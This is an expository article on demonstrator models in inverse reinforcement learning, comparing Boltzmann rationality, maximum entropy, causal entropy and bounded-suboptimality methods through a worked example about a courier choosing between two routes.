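# Demonstrator models for inverse reinforcement learning beyond maximum entropy, and how to choose among them

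## What is a demonstrator model, and why does reward learning need one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the area of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. The observed agent, called the demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or a machine. Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where it is hard to write down exactly how to weigh the considerations against each other. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses in robotics, global-scale navigation in Google Maps, and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic. Biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour.

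Inferring what someone wants from their actions requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. This assumption is called the demonstrator model (also "behavioural model" or "human model"). The usual model treats mistakes as random, with worse mistakes being less likely. Real mistakes often follow other patterns, and researchers have built a range of alternative models to describe them.

### From wants to actions, and back

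IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process, a framework taken from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to collect reward. A state is a situation the agent can be in, and an action is something the agent can do there. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, representing how much the agent wants it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

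The remaining term is the Q-value, the total expected future reward of taking a given action now and then acting by a stated policy (here the optimal one unless the text says otherwise). For state s, action a and next state s', it satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q(s', a') ],

where E averages over the possible next states and the maximum runs over the actions a' available there. In words, the value of an action is the reward of this step plus the discounted value of the best continuation. An optimal policy only takes actions whose Q-value is the highest in that state.

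Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover a reward function from a policy, or from samples of one, whereas reinforcement learning computes a policy from a reward function. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under this name in 1998, though Bajgar and colleagues trace essentially the same problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Economists do something similar when they infer preferences from purchases, though usually for single decisions rather than long sequences.

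Bayes' rule makes the inversion exact. Write R for a candidate reward function and D for the observed behaviour. Then

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The prior, P(R), is how plausible each reward R is before the behaviour D is observed, and the posterior, P(R | D), is how plausible it is afterwards. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would behave as observed. Calculating it requires a demonstrator model, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify what that model should be. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) begins this step of its derivation with "Somehow, we need to specify the likelihood".

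Ramachandran and Amir put the problem in this form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They assumed that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time, so the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices in it. The transition probabilities cancel because, as Bajgar and colleagues note, they multiply P(D | R) by the same amount for every candidate reward.

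Choosing the prior also takes some judgement. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior for an observer who knows nothing, one centred on zero when most states matter little, and one with peaks at both extremes when a few goal states matter a lot. The prior loses influence as observations accumulate, at least between rewards that predict different behaviour, but the demonstrator model does not, because it is used to interpret every new observation.

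### A courier with two routes

Suppose a courier can take either of two routes from a depot to a customer. The short route saves 5 minutes but carries a 10% chance of a fall, while the long route is safe. Each minute has a penalty of 1 and a fall has a penalty of w, which the observer does not know. Each trip is a single decision, so discounting doesn't matter.

If the long route takes L minutes, its Q-value is −L. The Q-value of the short route is −(L − 5) − 0.1w. The short route is therefore better by

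5 − 0.1w,

whatever L is. The two routes tie at w = 50. A courier who minds a fall less than a 50-minute delay does better on the short route, and one who minds it more does better on the long route.

The observer watches ten trips and sees the short route on eight of them. It is tempting to conclude that w is below 50, since the courier evidently favours the short route. That conclusion already contains a demonstrator model, namely that the courier mostly does what is better. Other models give other answers:

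| Assumed courier | What 8 trips in 10 imply |
|---|---|
| Takes the better route 80% of the time | w is below 50 |
| Takes the worse route 80% of the time | w is above 50 |
| Never errs, and picks freely between equals | w is exactly 50 |

Together these answers cover every possible value of w, so the record alone rules out none of them. A courier need not be perverse to fit the second model, since one who wrongly thinks that falls almost never happen could also fit it. The model is implausible because of what we believe about couriers, not because of anything in the ten trips.

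Bayes' rule shows how much the inferred value of w depends on the demonstrator model. Suppose w is equally likely to be 20 or 80. At 20 the short route is better by 3, and at 80 it is worse by 3. Under the first model, eight short trips and two long ones have probability proportional to 0.8⁸ × 0.2² if w is 20, and to 0.2⁸ × 0.8² if w is 80. The ratio is 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1 in favour of 20. Under the second model it is 4,096 to 1 in favour of 80. If the courier takes the short route 80% of the time out of habit, regardless of how bad a fall would be, the odds stay even.

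More data would make an observer with the wrong model more certain of the wrong answer. With 80 short trips out of 100, the first two models give odds of 4⁶⁰ to 1, again in opposite directions. Whether the courier fell on one of the trips doesn't matter, because given the route, a fall is evidence about the road, and its probability cancels as above.

The first model is also limited, because it predicts the same behavior for w = 20 and w = 40. The short route is better in both cases, and the assumed error rate is the same. To estimate w rather than only bound it, the observer needs a model in which how often the courier takes the better route depends on how much better it is. Boltzmann rationality is the standard model of this kind.

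### Copying behaviour and recovering what the demonstrator wants

People use IRL either to get a machine to do a task the way the demonstrator does it or to learn what the demonstrator wants. The second purpose requires the inferred reward to match the demonstrator's real intentions. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the first purpose doesn't require this match, as long as the reward helps the machine imitate the demonstrator.

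Copying the courier doesn't require estimating w. A machine that takes the short route on a random 80% of trips is a faithful copy. A programmer could build it by assuming that the courier is mostly right and w = 20, or that the courier is mostly wrong and w = 80. Both assumptions predict the same behaviour, so choosing the wrong one doesn't make the copy any worse.

Suppose the courier's employer wants to give useful advice. If w is 20, the courier should always take the short route, which gains 3 on each trip that would otherwise have gone the long way. If w is 80, the courier should always take the long route. The two explanations fit the record equally well but lead to opposite advice. Watching more trips of the same kind will not distinguish them, because both make the same predictions for every such trip.

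Ramachandran and Amir prove that an apprentice who is unsure of the reward and wants to lose as little as possible on average should act optimally for the average reward under the posterior. With even odds on 20 and 80, that average is 50, where the routes tie, so the apprentice has no reason to prefer either. The first model in the table moves the average to about 20.01, which makes the short route the clear choice. The apprentice gets this preference only by combining the record with an assumption about the courier's mistakes.

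The two purposes overlap. A machine that imitates a demonstrator will eventually meet a situation the demonstrator never faced, and then it needs some idea of what the behaviour was for. Ramachandran and Amir therefore recommend learning the reward even when the goal is imitation, because the machine can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes. The more a situation differs from the recorded ones, the more the machine relies on the inferred reward, and therefore on the demonstrator model.

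Their experiments measured success at both tasks on randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated demonstrator. One had learned its policy by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimum. The other planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the problem required. The Bayesian method inferred rewards closer to the true ones, and produced better-performing policies, than an earlier algorithm that searches for rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal. Neither demonstrator chose its actions by the formula that the method assumed, so this is some evidence that a mildly wrong model can still be useful. It is weak evidence about people, since both simulated agents came close to optimal behaviour and the experimenters could check the inferred reward only because they had written the true one themselves.

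### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a correct demonstrator model does not usually single out one reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy and treats it as a central issue. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so an observer who assumes only that the demonstrator is optimal can never rule it out.

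Less trivial cases come from potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Then add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s'. Optimal behaviour stays the same.

Suppose the courier's short route runs through an alley with a potential of 10, every other place has a potential of 0, and γ = 1. The new reward adds 10 for entering the alley and subtracts 10 for leaving it. These changes cancel over the trip, so the short route is still better by 5 − 0.1w, even though the new reward, read literally, describes someone who strongly likes entering alleys and dislikes leaving them. The courier would also behave the same way in the middle of the alley, since every way out has the same penalty.

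Shaping always lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* show, so the differences between actions stay the same. A demonstrator model that depends only on those differences will therefore predict the same behaviour for the original and shaped rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

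Once the environment is fixed, more changes to the reward become harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which changes even unlimited data could not detect. For a demonstrator who follows either of the two standard noisy models with a known noise level, these are potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its expected reward the same.

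The second freedom can make a learned reward favour the wrong route when the environment changes. Let w be 30, so that a 10% chance of a fall lowers the courier's reward by 3 per short trip on average. A rival reward ignores falls and instead subtracts a flat 3 for using the short route, perhaps because the courier finds it ugly. The short route is better by 2 under both rewards, so no record of choices made at that risk could distinguish them. If the chance of a fall rises to 30% in winter, the short route becomes worse by 4 under the true reward but is still better by 2 under the rival. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result: when the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the data may place no constraint at all on the expected reward. Their proof requires that the reward can vary with an action's outcome as well as with the action.

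Skalse and Abate conclude that ambiguity of this kind is harmless for the standard models if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but that the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one. The courier example avoids the problem by stipulating that only minutes and falls matter and that each minute lowers the reward by 1, which leaves w as the only unknown. Practical systems often make similar stipulations, and their answers then depend partly on them. Theorists separately analyse the problem of using the wrong demonstrator model, which can make the answer wrong even when the reward has only one unknown.

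### Mistakes other than noise

Most IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator is optimal, or optimal apart from noise. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues, which found that human data differ observably from data synthesised under such assumptions. Skalse and Abate also doubt that any model of people will ever be error-free outside very narrow domains, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

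The courier's eight short trips and two long ones could have quite different causes. The simplest is noise, such as missing a turning on two mornings. Noise of this sort averages out over many trips, but a false belief, such as thinking that a fall is much less likely than 10%, causes a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction every day.

The courier may instead know the odds but weigh them unusually. The short route saves five minutes today, while the harm from an injury would be spread over the following weeks. Most IRL work assumes that people discount delay at a constant rate and treat a 10% chance of losing w as a loss of 0.1w, but behavioural research has repeatedly found that people often do neither. The courier might also plan only as far as the first junction and choose the short route because it looks quicker, without considering the slippery part beyond it.

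The order of the trips could also matter, but a count of eight in ten omits it. If the two long trips came first, the courier may still have been learning, trying both routes before settling on one. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator does not explore or change policy over time.

Finally, the courier may have been teaching someone. A demonstrator who is teaching chooses actions partly for what they will convey. *Showing versus Doing*, a study of teaching by demonstration, contrasts this with simply doing the task. If a trainee rode along on two mornings and the courier took the long route to teach it to them, those two trips are not evidence of how much the courier minds falling.

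## What do maximum entropy models assume about mistakes?

Of the causes just listed, the standard models keep only noise. The most common of them is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a')).

The sum runs over every action a' available in state s. The constant β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers higher-value actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β approaches infinity the demonstrator becomes optimal.

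This formula depends only on differences between Q-values, so the odds that the courier takes the short route are exp(β(5 − 0.1w)) to 1. Taking it on eight trips in ten means odds of 4 to 1, so β(5 − 0.1w) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, or w = 50 − 13.86/β.

| Assumed β | Inferred w |
|---|---|
| 0.277 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 22.3 |
| 1 | 36.1 |
| 2 | 43.1 |
| infinite | 50 |

The observer now has an estimate of w instead of a bound, but the estimate depends on β, and trips on one pair of routes contain no information about β. If β is below 0.277, the inferred w is negative, which would mean that the courier prefers falling to not falling. Trips on a different pair of routes would help the observer estimate β. If the short route saved 8 minutes at the same risk, a courier with β = 1 and w = 36.1 would take it on about 99% of trips, and a courier with β = 0.5 and w = 22.3 would take it on about 95%.

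### Where the exponential comes from

The entropy of a probability distribution, −Σ P log P, measures how spread out it is. Under the principle of maximum entropy, an observer chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the data. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies this principle to trajectories, or whole sequences of states and actions. It describes each trajectory ζ by a list of feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and models the trajectory's reward as a weighted sum θ·f(ζ) with unknown weights θ. It then requires the model's average feature counts to equal the demonstrator's average, f̃.

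Many distributions satisfy that requirement. To find the one with the highest entropy, maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and μ to the second, then set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers end up exactly where reward weights would go, and Ziebart and colleagues read them as reward weights.

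In the courier's case, the requirement that the short route make up 80% of trips already fixes both probabilities, so maximizing entropy doesn't change them. The derivation only adds the interpretation that the log of the odds, 1.386, is a difference in reward.

This derivation is about what a cautious observer should believe. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions one formal defence of it. Suppose an adversary chooses the true distribution from all those that fit the data, and the observer is penalised when something happens that the model gave a low probability. The maximum entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected penalty. That is a good reason to use it for prediction, but it isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow an exponential law.

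If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a policy that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts also earns the demonstrator's average reward, whatever the weights are. Under that assumption, matching the courier's counts guarantees a policy that does as well as the courier on average, but not an accurate estimate of w.

### Three models that often share a name

The 2008 model is a distribution over trajectories. Write R(ζ) for the total reward of a trajectory. When every action has a certain outcome, P(ζ) is proportional to exp(β R(ζ)), with β usually absorbed into the reward weights. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied this by the probability of each transition along the way:

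P(ζ) ∝ exp(β R(ζ)) × Π P(s' | s, a).

Maximum causal entropy is a later model, which Ziebart (2010) developed in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* for settings where information arrives over time. Here the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its own choices, given what it knows at each step. Gleave and Toyer derive the solution with multipliers, much as above:

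Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ V_soft(s') ]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp( β (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)) )

The first two lines form the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary Q-value with a smooth version that is always a little higher. For example, two equally good options are together worth (ln 2)/β more than either alone.

Boltzmann rationality, which Ramachandran and Amir used, has the same form as the maximum entropy model but uses the ordinary optimal Q-value instead of the soft one. A Boltzmann demonstrator may make a mistake now, but values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) call this "hard Q" and regard the soft version as the internally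 consistent one.

Papers often blur these distinctions. For example, *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the trajectory exponential and the soft Bellman policy as a single model, although its equations allow random transitions. These agree when outcomes are certain and there is no discounting. Maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality agree for a single decision, so both give w = 36.1 for the courier at β = 1. They can differ over several steps, even when nothing is random.

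Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the trajectory distribution and Boltzmann rationality with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch before splitting. The trajectory distribution gives each path a probability of one third. Boltzmann rationality gives one half to the separate path and one quarter to each of the others, because the demonstrator first chooses between two moves of equal value and then, on the shared stretch, between two branches. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias and object that it can make the best path less probable than a worse one.

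But the other two models also make an odd prediction. Under them, the demonstrator takes the shared stretch two thirds of the time only because it leads to two paths, and would still take it more often than not if the separate path were slightly better. The trajectory distribution is probably the better fit for someone who compares whole routes before setting out, and Boltzmann rationality for someone who decides at each junction.

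Ziebart and colleagues compared the two on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the most likely path under the trajectory distribution shared 78.8% of its distance with the path actually driven, against 77.3% for Boltzmann rationality and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The predicted path overlapped at least 90% of the driven one in 53.0% of trips under the trajectory distribution and 50.4% under Boltzmann rationality. Rawat and Rust report the result as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly, but the 78.8% is an average share of distance. The difference between the two models is statistically significant but small, and a difference in predictive accuracy is little evidence of whether either model recovered the drivers' real costs. Rawat and Rust also cite a much larger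 application, a 2024 Google Maps system that learned from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%, but that improvement doesn't test how travellers err either.

### What a risk of falling does to the trajectory distribution

The Pittsburgh model treated the outcome of every turn as certain. The courier's short route has a 10% chance of a fall, and the trajectory distribution is badly inaccurate in that case.

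It contains three trajectories: short without a fall, short with a fall, and long. Adding the weights of the first two and dividing by the weight of the third gives odds for the short route of

exp(5β) × (0.9 + 0.1 exp(−βw)) to 1.

The second factor never drops below 0.9, however bad a fall is. At β = 1 the odds of taking the short route are therefore at least 134 to 1, so the model predicts it on more than 99% of trips. If a courier takes the short route on 80% of trips, no value of w fits at β = 1 or at β = 0.5. A positive w fits only if β is between about 0.277 and 0.298, and the inferred w rises from zero to infinity across that range.

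The error comes from treating chance outcomes as the demonstrator's choices. Multiplying a trajectory's weight by a transition probability is the same as adding the log of that probability to its reward. An outcome with a 50% chance then lowers the trajectory's reward by only ln 2, about 0.69, and a large enough reward outweighs any such penalty. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a shortcut that leads to a reward of 1 or −100 with equal probability. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, the trajectory model predicts it will prefer the shortcut to a safe path, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

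Maximum causal entropy removes the problem by counting only the entropy that comes from the demonstrator's choices. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of this part and a second part that comes from the randomness of the world. Maximising this sum rewards the demonstrator for taking actions with uncertain outcomes. With causal entropy, the risk of a fall just lowers the courier's Q-value by its expected loss, 0.1w.

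Ziebart and colleagues stated that their approximation assumes that "transition randomness has a limited effect on behavior". *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later derived the 2008 model for random transitions without the heuristic step. The formula is the same, so its predictions about risk are no more plausible, and there is little reason to use the model for a domain like the courier's.

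### A courier who never makes a mistake

Economists arrived at the same equations by assuming that the agent is optimal. As Rawat and Rust recount, Rust in 1987 extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of single choices to sequences of choices, in a field now known as dynamic discrete choice. In Rust's model, each action a carries an extra reward ε(a), a shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The courier might have had a fragile parcel on two mornings out of ten, which made the long route better on those days.

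Suppose the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with mean zero and scale σ. The average value of the best action is then σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), and the probability that a given action is the best is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ). With σ = 1/β, these are the soft value and the policy of maximum causal entropy. Boltzmann rationality differs from this model over several steps because its Q-values ignore future shocks.

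The formula and the inferred w are the same under both readings, but the advice differs. With β = 1 and w = 36.1, the short route is better by 1.386 minutes on an average day. If the two long trips were mistakes, a rule of always taking the short route would gain the courier 0.2 × 1.386, or about 0.28 minutes per trip. If the courier had good reasons on those two days, the same rule would lose about 0.22 minutes per trip, because it would ignore those reasons. To tell which is true, an employer would have to ask the courier or find out what was different about those mornings.

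Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the assumptions about shocks are made largely for convenience. They call the extreme-value distribution restrictive and note that normally distributed shocks would give no such closed formulas. They also call it restrictive to assume that shocks are independent over time, an assumption violated by a courier who avoids the slippery route for a week because of a sore ankle.

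### Mistakes from limited deliberation

Taken literally, maximum causal entropy describes someone who enjoys being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. A more natural reading is that the person is unpredictable because thinking takes effort.

Suppose the courier starts out undecided between n options and must spend effort to narrow them down. One can measure the narrowing by log n − H(P), the drop in entropy from an even spread to the final choice probabilities P. If each unit of narrowing costs 1/β, the courier does best by maximising

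Σ P(a) Q(a) + (1/β) H(P),

and the solution is the exponential formula again. Rawat and Rust point to a related 2015 model by Matejka and McKay, in which a person decides how much to find out about the options before choosing, with entropy as the measure of cost. That model covers a single choice. Extending it to a sequence means treating the person's changing beliefs as part of the state, which makes the problem much harder.

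If the amount of thought per decision is capped, each decision still follows an exponential formula, but β changes with the stakes. With two routes, a cap of 0.19 units (0.69 would remove all doubt) lets the courier pick the better route 80% of the time, whether it is better by one minute or by fifty. This is the first courier from the earlier table, whose record gives only a bound on w. Estimation relied on worse mistakes being rarer, which requires the courier to trade thought for minutes saved at a constant rate. People under time pressure may be closer to having a fixed cap.

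### What the noise has to look like

All of these models assume that a mistake becomes exponentially less likely as the loss it causes grows. For a choice between two actions at β = 1, an error that wastes 1 minute happens 27% of the time, one that wastes 3 minutes happens 5% of the time, and one that wastes 10 minutes happens about once in 22,000 choices. The last figure seems too low for anyone who is ever distracted. A single bad blunder can therefore change the estimated reward a lot, because it is very unlikely under the model unless the demonstrator wanted the result.

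Maximum entropy models also assume that mistakes are independent from one step to the next, so an observer using one counts ten trips as ten separate pieces of evidence. If the courier actually picks a route each Monday and keeps to it all week, ten working days include only two decisions, and the observer will be far too confident.

Maximum entropy models also assume that two errors are equally likely if they lose the same amount of reward. In a choice between two options, the better one is always more likely. So if a systematic error makes the courier choose the worse of two routes more often, it will be mistaken for a preference for that route.

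Finally, the Q-values come from the true transition probabilities, so the model assumes the demonstrator knows them. If the courier underestimates the chance of a fall, the observer concludes that the courier doesn't much mind falling.

A good fit to the data is weak evidence for these assumptions. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward of each action to the log of its observed probability always reproduces the behaviour perfectly under the soft Bellman equation, whether the demonstrator is biased or noisy. The observer can test the assumptions only by restricting the reward, as in the courier example, or by watching the demonstrator in more than one environment.

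Under an exponential formula, the odds between two options depend only on their own values, so adding or removing a third option doesn't change those odds. Economists call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is doubtful whenever some options resemble each other.

Suppose the street on the short route has a pavement on each side, both equally quick and slippery, and a modeller lists them as two routes. Each keeps its 4 to 1 odds over the long route, so the probabilities become 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. The long route's share drops from 20% to 11%, although nothing that matters to the courier has changed. This happens because the model draws an independent shock for each pavement, even though a fragile parcel would count equally against both.

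Treating the two pavements as separate options also distorts the inference. If the courier takes the short route on 80% of trips, split evenly between the pavements, each pavement has 40% against the long route's 20%. The odds are then 2 to 1, and at β = 1 the inferred w is 43.1 instead of 36.1. Making the pavement a separate, later choice restores 36.1 under Boltzmann rationality, but not under maximum causal entropy, whose soft value still gives the short route a bonus of ln 2 for having two pavements. Later models correct this by letting similar options share their noise, but the modeller still has to decide which options are similar.

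## What can be learned without a probability model of mistakes?

The earliest IRL algorithms needed no model of mistakes because they assumed that the demonstrator never made any. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a known policy and describes every reward function for which that policy is optimal. Some later methods also rule out reward functions instead of weighing them by probability, but they allow the demonstrator to fall short of the optimal return by a limited amount.

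### Strict optimality

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ the matrix under another action a. The value of each state under the demonstrator's policy is V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average:

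(P₁ − Pₐ) V ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the definition of the Q-value. Since V is a fixed matrix times R, the conditions are linear inequalities in R, and standard linear programming software can solve them quickly.

A reward that is equal everywhere satisfies all of these conditions, so the observer needs another criterion for choosing among solutions. Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the demonstrated action beats the next best one by the largest margin. This requires a cap on the size of the reward, since doubling the reward doubles the margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, calls such a criterion a secondary objective and notes that different studies use different ones.

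If a courier takes the short route on 80% of trips, the only possible answer is w = 50, where the two routes tie. This is the courier's version of the all-equal reward. If the courier had taken the short route every time, w could be anything up to 50, and the margin of 5 − 0.1w would be widest at the lowest w allowed. If w can't be negative, the margin criterion therefore gives w = 0, meaning that the courier doesn't mind falling at all, although w = 49 fits the record equally well. Skalse and Abate also proved that strict optimality is not robust to any misspecification.

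### Doing as well as an imperfect demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the demonstrator tries to maximise a weighted sum of known features, "without necessarily succeeding". Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with a random one. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops once the margin falls below a chosen tolerance. Then, whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the demonstrator.

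For the courier, the list would contain "always short" and "always long". For any w, one of these must be at least as good as the courier, but choosing it requires knowing whether w is above or below 50. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and choose. Alternatively, a program can mix them to match the courier's feature counts, which here reproduces the courier's 80/20 split, including any mistakes.

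The guarantee therefore holds for a demonstrator of any quality, but it only promises performance close to that demonstrator's or better. In the paper's driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The policy learned from the nasty style scored 0.133 on the collision feature, against 0.117 for the demonstration. Another style kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and its learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane and about 0.01 for collisions. A driver who hated collisions but never noticed the other cars could have produced the same demonstration. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

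Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, let the demonstrator miss the margin at a price. For each demonstrated path yᵢ they require

θ·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ θ·f(y) + L(y) for every path y.

As before, f(y) lists a path's features and θ their weights. The loss L(y) grows as y departs from the demonstrated path; it could count the states that y visits and the demonstrator didn't. The slack ζᵢ lets the demonstrated path fall short of the required margin, and the algorithm looks for small weights that need little slack. An all-zero reward now needs a lot of slack, so it is no longer an easy solution.

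Applying this to the courier shows how much depends on L. Let D = 5 − 0.1w be the advantage of the short route, and let L be 1 for the route not taken. Each short trip needs slack of 1 − D and each long trip needs 1 + D, with zero as the minimum. Over eight short trips and two long ones, the total is 10 − 6D up to D = 1, and it rises after that. Ignoring the preference for small weights, the best fit is D = 1, or w = 40. Six short trips out of ten would also give 40, as would nine. Setting L to 2 would give 30 instead. The majority of trips determines which route looks better, but the modeller's choice of L determines by how much. (Penalising the square of the slack, which Ratliff and colleagues also allow, gives w = 44 for L = 1 and makes the estimate depend on the 80%.)

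This matters less for Ratliff and colleagues' goal, which was to copy behaviour on new maps. They describe the method as agnostic about whether a real reward exists. From one example path along a road, their planner learned to follow roads in an unseen part of a satellite image, and from one path through trees it learned to stay hidden. Maximum margin planning tolerates occasional lapses in the examples, but it cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a preference.

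### Stating how much the demonstrator can lose

Feasible-set methods replace the slack with an explicit limit on the demonstrator's loss. The occupancy d(s, a) is the share of its discounted time that the demonstrator spends taking action a in state s. If r is the list of rewards for all state-action pairs, the demonstrator's average reward is r·d, and its loss compared with the best policy is

SubOpt(r, d) = max r·d' − r·d,

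where the maximum runs over every occupancy d' that some policy can produce. For a given reward r, the ε-suboptimal set contains every occupancy whose loss is at most ε. An observer who knows d but not r can use the same inequality the other way round:

R(d; ε) = { r : SubOpt(r, d) ≤ ε }.

This is the feasible reward set for a demonstrator with suboptimality bound ε. Setting ε to zero restores the assumption of strict optimality. The definition doesn't include probabilities of mistakes, so it treats one large mistake and a hundred small ones alike if they lose the same amount in total.

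Suppose someone declares that the courier loses at most 0.5 minutes per trip on average. If the short route is better, the courier loses 5 − 0.1w on the 20% of trips that go the long way, so

0.2(5 − 0.1w) ≤ 0.5, which gives w ≥ 25.

If the long route is better, the courier loses 0.1w − 5 on the other 80%, so

0.8(0.1w − 5) ≤ 0.5, which gives w ≤ 56.25.

The feasible set is therefore every w from 25 to 56.25. It includes some values above 50, which Boltzmann rationality excludes. At these values, the courier usually takes the worse route but loses little by doing so.

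These bounds assume that the courier's long-run share is exactly 80%, which ten trips are too few to establish. If it were 70%, the same ε would give a range of about 33 to 57.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies what an observer can learn by adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one. An optimal demonstrator shows that the other actions are no better, but not how much worse they are. If an imperfect demonstrator takes one of those actions and is known to lose little, that action can't be much worse. For example, if an optimal courier always takes the short route, the long route's loss of 5 − 0.1w minutes per trip can't be negative, so w is at most 50. If a trainee always takes the long route and is known to lose at most 1 minute per trip, then 5 − 0.1w ≤ 1, so w is at least 40.

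Poiani and colleagues prove the general version. They write each feasible reward as a shaping term minus a penalty on actions that the optimal demonstrator never takes. They then show that each imperfect demonstrator adds linear limits on those penalties. The limits apply only to actions that the imperfect demonstrator takes, and they help only if it behaves differently from the optimal one and its bound is small enough.

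### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require any demonstrator to be optimal. Each of K demonstrators has an occupancy dₖ and a declared bound εₖ, and the joint feasible set is the intersection of their individual feasible sets. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, because otherwise shrinking the reward would be enough to satisfy any positive bound. In the courier example, fixing the penalty for a minute at 1 prevents this.

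Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged. If a second courier always takes the long route, also with ε = 0.5, those choices imply that w is at least 45, which narrows the range from 25–56.25 to 45–56.25. A third courier who always takes the short route, with the same bound, implies that w is at most 55. The range is then 45–55, and none of the three couriers needs to be optimal.

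Kim and colleagues show that the set gets strictly smaller exactly when the new bound is below the largest loss the new demonstrator would have under any reward still in the set. The always-long courier would lose 2.5 at w = 25, so any declared bound below 2.5 would have narrowed the original range. They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check, ε < α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. This condition is very demanding, because at ε = 0.1, the value in their experiments, it can hold only if n is below ten.

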